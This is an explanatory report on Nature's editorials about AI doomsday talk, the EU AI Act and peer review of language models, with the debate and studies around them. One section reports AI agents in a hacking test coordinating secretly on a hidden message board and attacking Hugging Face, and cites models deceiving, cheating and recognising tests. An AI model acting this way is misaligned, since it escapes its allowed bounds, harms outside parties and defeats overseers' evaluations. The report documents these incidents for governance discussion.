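# Nature's editorials on AI risk, regulation and safety summits since 2023

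## The June 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday

The British weekly science journal *Nature* publishes unsigned editorials giving its own view alongside its research papers. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the editors have used them to take positions on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), including the European Union's AI Act, outside scrutiny of AI models and the international summits on AI safety. An early example, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", appeared in late June 2023 (volume 618, pages 885–886). The editors attacked the growing habit of discussing AI as a threat to human survival and asked for attention to the damage AI was already doing.

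### What an editorial is and what weight it has

*Nature* publishes several kinds of article that are easy to confuse. Reporters write the news under their own names. Outside experts sign the comment pieces and letters, which give only their own views, while research papers go through peer review. Editorials have no byline and give the journal's own view. Philip Campbell, then editor-in-chief, told the magazine *The Scientist* in about 2010 that *Nature*'s editorials had always been unsigned and that they represent "the voice of the publication", as Grant reported in *Editorials*. Editorials in the American journal *Science* are all signed, and its masthead carries a notice that they reflect their authors' individual views.

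Garfield's *Untitled and Anonymous Editorials And Other Forms of Provincialism* criticized unsigned editorials, complaining that everybody knows an individual wrote them and that the British science press in particular omits the name to give the view authority. The editor-in-chief typically writes *Nature*'s editorials, according to the CCCA, an Austrian climate research network. It adds that such articles consist more of assessments and opinions than of objective facts.

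The authority of an editorial is harder to measure. *Framing the Challenge of Climate Change in Nature and Science Editorials*, by Hulme, Obermeister and colleagues, examined nearly 500 editorials from 1966 to 2016 and credits the two journals with considerable influence on scientific priorities. The evidence that policy officials use the journal's research is firmer. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, by Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), found that 6.9% of *Nature* papers published since 2015 appear in the documents of intergovernmental organisations such as the United Nations and the World Bank, compared with 4.2% for *Science* and 0.71% across all journals. Those figures cover research papers, so they show that policy officials know the journal, but not whether they act on its opinions. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director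 of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the opinions matter a good deal. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he says he answered the AI editorial partly because *Nature* has a "bigger pulpit" in science policy than even the most distinguished individual scientist. Price was criticising the editors for misusing their influence, so he had no reason to understate it.

*Nature* seems to have less influence with the general public. It endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020, and a later experiment compared 2,000 voters who were shown the endorsement with 2,000 who were not. Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reported little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates, but Donald Trump's supporters trusted the journal much less after reading it. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction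 of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran the analysis and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, though they found weaker evidence that it spread to scientists in general. An election endorsement is an unusual kind of editorial, however, and voters are not the journal's usual readers. An editorial about which AI risks deserve funding and legislation is aimed more at people who already take the journal seriously.

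### The spring of 2023

By the time the editors wrote, warnings about extinction had spread from specialists to government in about three months. ChatGPT had set off a surge of interest in AI and sharpened the argument over regulation, the technology news site DIGIT noted that June. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists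 among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park that November. The government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning of the week before.

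### The editors' case

In response to these events, the editors reported that many AI researchers and ethicists they had spoken to were frustrated by "the doomsday talk dominating debates about AI", and they gave two reasons for calling such talk a problem. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, reproduced the passage on its website.

One reason is that doomsday talk encourages governments to compete over AI. It presents AI as an all-powerful machine, and governments that believe in such a machine compete to develop it so that they can benefit from it and control it. That competition helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulating the industry. The editors did not explain why competition would weaken those arguments, but presumably a government that thinks it is in a race will hesitate to slow down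 its own companies.

The editors then added that an arms race in AI-powered military technology was already under way and was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict, "doomsday, perhaps", though of a kind that the extinction debate seldom covers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, interpret this as a further result of the competition that doomsday talk encourages. The editorial mentions the arms race alongside the competition between nations but doesn't blame the talk for it. The editors accepted that AI could contribute to a catastrophe but rejected the story in which the machine itself is the threat.

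The editors' other reason was that doomsday talk lets a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation about risk and regulation while other communities are left out. They quoted Amba Kak, the director of the AI Now Institute, who said that the letters written by industry leaders are "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this ...".

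The British announcement of 7 June fits the complaint fairly well. Officials quoted five people in it besides Sunak, all of them executives, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the AI company Faculty. According to the announcement, Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. The two open letters fit the complaint less well. Many academics signed the extinction statement, including philosophers, legal scholars and climate scientists, and the pause letter contains the demand that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

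Both reasons rest on what philosophers now call the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. The editors compared the doomsday warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues, a phrase that Price takes as a slur on the motives of the scientists who gave the warnings. The editorial ended by saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", but that serious discussion of "actual risks", and action to contain them, are. Within a month, Price and Connelly (2023) quoted this ending in *Nature and the Machines*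 and urged the journal to reconsider.

### What the talk does, and what deserves attention

The editorial makes several kinds of claims that need different evidence, but most are about cause and effect. It says that talk of an AI doomsday makes nations compete, attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation, lets executives dominate the debate and distracts from present harms. Researchers could in principle check each of these claims by tracking investment, reading bills or counting whom legislators and newspapers consult.

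Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, rebuilt the distraction argument as a list of premises. The first four are supposed effects of existential-risk talk: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies that steer public discussion towards future risks, and politicians who do the same with legislation. A further premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. The paper then asks whether each effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if it were real. Causation is hard to establish because ChatGPT set off both the investment boom and the wave of warnings, so the two would have risen together even if neither influenced the other. The British press release is also weak evidence of causation. It announced Palantir's new European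 headquarters too, and a government advertising its technology sector would probably have quoted executives whatever anyone had said about extinction.

The editors' evidence on these points was testimony from researchers they had interviewed and from Kak. This is decent evidence that people who work on present harms felt crowded out, but weak evidence about why investors invest or governments compete.

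The pause letter also fits poorly with the claim about regulation, since its signatories asked for new regulatory authorities, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. They also wanted to end what they called an "out-of-control" race between laboratories. This does not refute the editors, whose claim was about the effects of such warnings rather than the signatories' intentions. A warning meant to stop a race can still persuade a defence ministry that the race is worth winning. Settling the matter therefore requires evidence of how governments and investors responded, because the letters alone cannot show this.

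Unlike the editorial's two causal charges, the title's demand that present harms get attention ahead of existential risk is a judgement about priorities. It depends on how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, how much anyone can do about it now, and how much weight to give to people who do not yet exist. No study of investment flows could establish it. The demand could be right even if doomsday talk had never diverted any money, simply because the present harms are certain and can be remedied. Companies might also profit from fear of a danger that was nonetheless real, in which case the charges could hold and the demand still be wrong. By setting "actual risks" against existential ones, the editors treated the question of likelihood as closed. Their two charges do not help answer that question, because they concern only the consequences of talking about doomsday.

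The people the editorial criticised may not have disagreed with it about present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that industry and governments should "also" confront the threat to human existence while dealing with misuse and misinformation. The pause letter opens its list of worries with propaganda and lost jobs. The disagreement was over how much attention each danger deserved, and whether attention to one draws it away from another.

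### Others who held the view

The editors took up an opinion that several researchers had already argued in public that spring. In mid-May, after Hinton had begun to warn about the technology, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute published a short comment, *No need to wait for the future*. They wrote that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI", and they described those dangers more concretely than the *Nature* editors did. A recruitment program might favour men for a computing job because it has learned that most computer experts are men. The programmers' website Stack Overflow had to ban answers written by ChatGPT, which looked human but were wrong more often than not. A medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. Mittelstadt and Wachter also stated that AI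 was not on a path towards machines that surpass human intelligence, which the *Nature* editors only implied. Their ranking of priorities depends heavily on that forecast, so anyone who doubts it has much less reason to accept the ranking.

In June, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru questioned why the people warning about AI were often those who had invested large sums in it, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked for a focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues cite both as examples of the distraction argument. A week before the editorial, a group of AI researchers that included Nuria Oliver and Bernhard Schölkopf made a similar case in *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation. They called superhuman AI an even more speculative idea than AI with general human ability.

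The most careful version of the argument appeared on the same day as the extinction statement, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an essay on the website of the AI research group fast.ai. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that recent advances had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, but denied that this made it a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the danger is further off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can foresee, the harms AI is already doing should come first. They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help is likely to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and to do it sooner.

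Lazar and colleagues disagreed with the *Nature* editors about regulation. The editors thought doomsday talk weakened the case for regulating the industry. Lazar and colleagues observed that industry leaders were calling for regulation, and feared that the rules they proposed would "further cement their power". Evidence for one worry can count against the other, because the passage of a law that entrenched the largest companies would suggest that the case for regulation had not weakened. Lazar and colleagues also claimed less about cause and effect, writing that a focus on rogue AI "might exacerbate" the more likely risks, while the editors stated without qualification that it fuels competition. They endorsed the precautionary principle, asked for institutions that could deal with present harms and also prepare for new ones, and thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation but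 not dominate it.

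## Replies to the editorial and tests of its central claim

Price and Connelly posted their reply on 22 July 2023. Both had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies the dangers the editors wanted people to stop talking about. Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, was then its director.

They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also saw near and distant dangers as connected. For instance, if addictive apps are feeding a mental health crisis, society will cope worse with every other threat. Only people who follow the latest advances will notice some near-term dangers, such as the use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction.

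Price and Connelly's more serious complaint was that a journal as influential as *Nature* had dismissed a warning from many leading scientists in the field without comparable expertise on the other side. They called this "inappropriate and irresponsible" and compared it with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals for the booster rockets, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price and Connelly concluded that decision-makers should listen to experts, expect unwelcome news from them, and ignore attacks on experts' motives unless the attacks bear on their credibility.

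The comparison has a weakness, which Price and Connelly partly admit. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part that failed, but nobody has yet built the machine that AI researchers fear. Price later acknowledged that there are "major figures on both sides" of the AI debate. Advice to listen to the experts helps little when they disagree, so he needed an argument about what to do in the meantime.

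In October 2023, *Nature* printed a short signed letter from the pair, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*. Its title is milder than the July reply because it adds long-term risks to the agenda without disputing that present harms belong there. Printing the letter did not mean that the editors had conceded the point.

### Big bang, low bar

Price expanded the argument in "Big Bang, Low Bar", published in *Royal Society Open Science* in May 2024. He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He hoped the slogan would become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". The reasoning comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who pointed out that hospitals and courts handle errors differently. An emergency room tests many healthy people with chest pain because missing a heart attack does far more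 harm than an unnecessary test, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Price gives no formula, but in a simple version, let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *T* the largest expected loss that people are willing to disregard. They can ignore the disaster only if *p* × *L* is less than *T*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *T*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times greater, this limit on the probability is a thousand times lower.

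Price uses commercial aviation to estimate an acceptable level of risk from AI that threatens the species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year. He rounds the resulting rate, one accident in roughly 12 million flights, to one in 10 million and calls it a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price's bound is 100 times lower than the managers' target and 100,000 times lower than the engineers' estimate.

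The figure is hard to apply to AI. Airlines repeat the same flights millions of times, but it's unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is one new model, one year or the whole future of the technology. The figure also doesn't account for the size of the loss, which is the point of the principle. If an airliner carries 200 people, human extinction would kill 40 million times as many, and reducing the tolerable risk in proportion gives one in 400 trillion, a level of safety that nobody could demonstrate for any technology.

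This is close to the objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger without a weapon promises his victim an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. If a large enough reward makes up for any improbability, the victim should pay. By the same reasoning, anyone could block any technology by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price calls this point reasonable but answers that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection has little relevance to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

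As evidence, Price cites a 2021 survey from the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many users already worry about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) briefly mentions better evidence, a survey of machine-learning researchers. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction, 500,000 times the airline figure. These numbers are guesses, but Price notes that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

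Price's answer to the mugging objection works, but it makes the principle less necessary. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of extinction needs no special rule to take it seriously. The principle matters more for someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 and concludes that the subject is a waste of time. Price is addressing such people when he says that the bar for dismissing the risk is "exceedingly high", even for experts.

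The principle identifies the risks that nobody should ignore, but not how to divide attention and money among them. That depends largely on what the money would achieve. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% and no known research would lower it, while a law requiring audits would halve the number of people wrongly refused loans. The next million pounds should then go to the audits. But if spending it on research would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, that would save eight million lives on average, and the research should come first. Price accepts that money and time are limited, but his only advice is to take a "joined-up approach" that avoids inefficient specialisation. He cites *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, in which Sætra and Danaher (2023) call for separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. They fear that society may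 otherwise manage neither short-term nor long-term risks properly.

Price therefore has a good answer to the editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", but a weaker one to Lazar and colleagues, who never asked people to stop discussing extreme risks.

### Does the talk distract anyone?

The editors could accept everything Price says about risk and still complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examined that complaint premise by premise and found most of it unsupported. One co-author, Uuk, has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, but the other six are academics, mostly philosophers at European universities.

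In response to the claim that warnings about AI increase hype and investment, they agree that investment soared. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that the warnings, rather than ChatGPT, caused this growth. Some of the warnings, such as those about biological weapons, don't involve an all-powerful machine. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

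Swoboda and colleagues also respond to the claim that executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation. They reply that executives have long been prominent in policy debates about their own industries, including tobacco and energy, because they have power and money. They add that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulation. However, the tobacco comparison does not explain why AI executives signed a statement about extinction, because tobacco executives played down the dangers of their product.

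Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in February 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company withdrew the feature. That July, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But the OpenAI example is weak evidence, because a company can warn about a distant danger in public while silencing its staff about a nearer one.

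The last alleged effect is that politicians focus their legislation on future AI. The evidence against the editors is better here. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The authors concede, however, that the British safety summit emphasised existential risk. They consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of air pollution.

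Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all these effects were real, they need not distract anyone from present harms, because attention is not always fixed and concern about one danger of AI can increase concern about others. They point to search data and continued funding for AI ethics groups, which suggest that interest in present harms held steady or grew. They accept that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a laboratory worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning training data, while one worried about extinction might regard that work as ineffective. Their strongest point is that the editors never supplied evidence for these effects, but their own examples are too few to show that the effects are absent.

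### Three experiments on public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group in each experiment read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their topic would differ between groups.

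Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they were asked only whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

The doomsday headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the increase was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The P values are adjusted for the large number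 of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Experiment (2024) | Rating of immediate risks | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| June | Capability, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | Likelihood, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| May | Impact, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
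| June | Impact, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, is what the editors would have predicted, but it falls just short of statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. A rough calculation from the June figures gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for this change, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Participants in June also rated immediate risks well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

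The paper's title is stronger than these results, which show no consistent distraction but cannot rule out a small one. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The method also makes distraction hard to detect. People rated each risk separately and could score both highly, whereas a minister with room for only one bill has to choose. They also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is a poor substitute for months of news coverage.

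A larger gap is that the experiments measured the attention of individuals, while the *Nature* editors were complaining about governments, investors and the choice of experts. Voters may worry about biased software as much as ever while a ministry moves its staff to a different problem. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that the results count against "a simple individual-level distraction hypothesis". They consider the questions about institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation still open, and they cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposite view, that influential governance agendas can hide documented harms.

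### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have themselves decided to talk about something else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, want policies against the most severe risks of AI, including extinction. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they looked for messages that would persuade the public to demand such policies. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

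Unlike separate ratings, this method forces people to choose. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six themes. With only three messages per theme, one badly written message can pull down the average, as happened with mental health. The test also measured what people found persuasive in a survey, without requiring them to sign anything.

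The result supports the editors' advice to talk about today's harms, but for a different reason from theirs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about lost jobs or harm to children will lead to independent audits, safety tests before release and liability rules, which would also help to prevent a catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could stall at superficial measures like age limits for chatbots. They also found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters and the summit. If the public paid so little attention to extinction, it can't have distracted them much. Sunak's quick response to the extinction statement suggests that governments paid more attention.

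### The hypothetical risks since 2023

When the editors set "actual risks" against existential ones, the evidence for an AI that escapes human control consisted mostly of arguments. In February 2026 Bengio, who had signed both open letters and chairs the International AI Safety Report, said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* lists early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness among them. A model with situational awareness can recognise, for example, when someone is testing it, which makes tests before release less reliable. Bengio has warned about such dangers for years and is hardly neutral, but he was referring to observed behaviour that others can check. He also complained that people give too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians in power, a worry the *Nature* editors could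 easily share.

A more striking case followed in July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, on a very difficult hacking test. Each agent was supposed to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a successor with more, which assigned jobs to the rest. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

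Much of this account comes from investigators outside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, described a coordinated attack that lasted several days. It was written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for the analysis and restricted it to events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators therefore had less to say about what happened before and after.

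The incident undermines the line that the editors drew in 2023 between doomsday scenarios and present harms. Software that leaves its test environment, organises itself and attacks outsiders then belonged to the first group. It has now damaged a real company, so even a regulator who cared only about present harms would have to deal with it. None of this shows that AI is likely to destroy humanity. The agents were looking for ways to beat a test, and they broke into one company.

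## The European AI Act and independent scrutiny of AI models

Half a year after attacking doomsday talk, *Nature*'s editors turned to the law that the European Union was preparing. Their editorial *There are holes in Europe's AI Act* (11 January 2024) said that researchers could help to fill the holes. According to its summary, scientists had been promised "a front-row seat" while the EU designed its regulatory structures, and they should seize it. The title and summary do not identify the holes. The finished law gave scientists a formal role in enforcement, but it may also regulate some of their own work.

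The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to the risk of its uses. It bans a few practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems, such as those for border control or law enforcement, if they manage the risks, check data quality, keep logs and allow human oversight. One estimate, made while the Act was being drafted, was that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations under it.

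Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots like ChatGPT. The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from hackers.

### The scientists' seat

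Scientists' main formal role under the Act is on a panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) records that the Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026. By then the duties for general-purpose models had applied for ten months. The panel helps to enforce a finished law rather than design one, although its members advise on how to test models and which ones count as a systemic risk.

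The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This excludes the executives whose influence the editors had resented in 2023, but not the technologists. Most members are academics, and the Commission lists their fields as mainly technical, such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and measuring computing power. A separate Advisory Forum, announced on the same day in the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), includes civil society and industry.

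The panel has also discussed the dangers the editors wanted people to talk about less. Bengio is a member, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission did not name the incidents, but the meeting came three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

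The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. A model that can help amateurs break into power stations might be one example. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the company to act or close the alert.

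Gathering evidence for such an alert could be difficult. If the panel needs a company's internal documents, the member in charge must get the support of at least 20 colleagues and show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office can still refuse, partly to protect trade secrets. If it agrees, only that member and two helpers may see the documents, so most of those voting on an alert might never see the evidence behind it. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons for refusing a request for documents, but not for closing an alert.

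The Commission itself has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act, either to investigate a systemic risk or to check whether a company is obeying the law when its documents don't settle the question. The office can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

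The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learns in training) and as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its model to pass them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the company broke the law.

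These powers go well beyond those that researchers outside the companies normally have. Their use depends on the AI Office, since the panel can only advise and warn. The office may also be short of people. In a July 2026 amendment, EU legislators wrote that the Commission should give it enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

### When publishing a model may fall under the Act

The same law may treat a researcher as a provider. But it exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Act should respect the freedom of science.

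Wernick and Meding (2025), of the University of Tübingen, argue in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that these exemptions are narrower than they look. They point out that most AI researchers also upload their code and models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which conferences encourage. The Act applies once someone places a system or model on the EU market, and offering a free download can count. On their reading, the research exemption covers only putting a model into service, for instance inside a laboratory or with a research partner, and not releasing it publicly.

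Wernick and Meding argue that publication is not necessarily part of research, because the Oxford dictionary defines research as systematic investigation and scientists can investigate something without uploading the results. They also doubt that many projects meet the exemption's "sole purpose" test, since researchers often work with companies and can't foresee who will turn their model into a product. Even putting a demonstration on a website may make a model a regulated system.

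The consequences for a small research group could be serious. Anyone who provides a high-risk system must plan its risk management in advance and continue it until the system is retired, which can be long after a doctoral student has graduated. Fines are up to €15 million for breaking the rules on high-risk systems and up to €35 million for banned practices. Wernick and Meding add that legislators never reviewed the Act's effect on academic research, and that critics had faulted early drafts for lacking a research exemption.

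Their warning is useful, but the appeal to the dictionary is the weakest part of the argument. A court would probably give more weight to the law's stated aim of protecting science. The definition of making a model available also requires a "commercial activity", and a university group that posts a free model can reasonably argue that it is not engaged in one. Much research concerns AI that the Act does not regulate, and a separate exemption covers many open-source systems, though not high-risk or banned ones. The danger is greatest for researchers who publish tools for sensitive uses such as face recognition or hiring.

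The European Commission's answers to common questions have not removed the doubt, because they explain the exemption for work before a model's release, and the problem begins with the release. A clear rule for academic publication would help, but a generous one could let companies pass off product development as science. The boundary between the two also matters for safety, because the attack on Hugging Face grew out of a company's own test.

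### Peer review for language models

*Nature*'s editors asked companies to publish more about their models at a time when lawyers were debating whether publishing a model might bring it under the Act. *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial of 18 September, argued that peer review is good for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It accompanied a paper on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and complained that none of the most widely used models "has faced independent peer review in a research journal". *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025) reported that the editors praised DeepSeek for submitting its main claims to referees and thought the process could reduce some of the risks.

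Companies had usually taught models to reason by showing them step-by-step examples written by people, which is expensive. According to a summary by cdmHUB, an online research community, DeepSeek instead rewarded R1 for correct answers and penalised it for wrong ones, and the model began checking its own work. Referees are well placed to examine whether the experiments support that conclusion, whether the comparisons with other models are fair, and whether the paper describes the method fully enough for others to repeat it. In response to the referees' comments, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety.

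However, referees mostly judge the manuscript, and an accurate manuscript can describe a dangerous model. They may learn what kinds of data a company used but be unable to search it for private or stolen material. In a few months of unpaid reading, they will also miss behaviour that appears once in a million conversations, and users can learn little about the next version of a model from the approval of this one. R1 had been publicly available since January 2025, so the review could improve the account of the model but not delay its release.

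Outside tests fill part of this gap, and they are easier when a company releases its model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Huan Sun of Ohio State University tried R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing and plotting data, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), a report by a *Nature* journalist. R1 was not the most accurate model, but it was one of the best at combining ability with low cost. Any group with enough computers could repeat the test. A company that keeps its weights secret can still submit a paper, but referees would have to take more of it on trust.

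One critic of the R1 paper, who studies AI governance, thought its review left too many questions unanswered. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* welcomes the publication but asks what standards people should apply when companies present their models as scientific achievements. Its proposals include compulsory documentation of training data, ethics review by people from several disciplines, and independent audits. Audits would do the most to answer those questions, because an auditor can examine the model itself. The AI Act now gives the Commission that power, and some governments also test models through their AI safety institutes.

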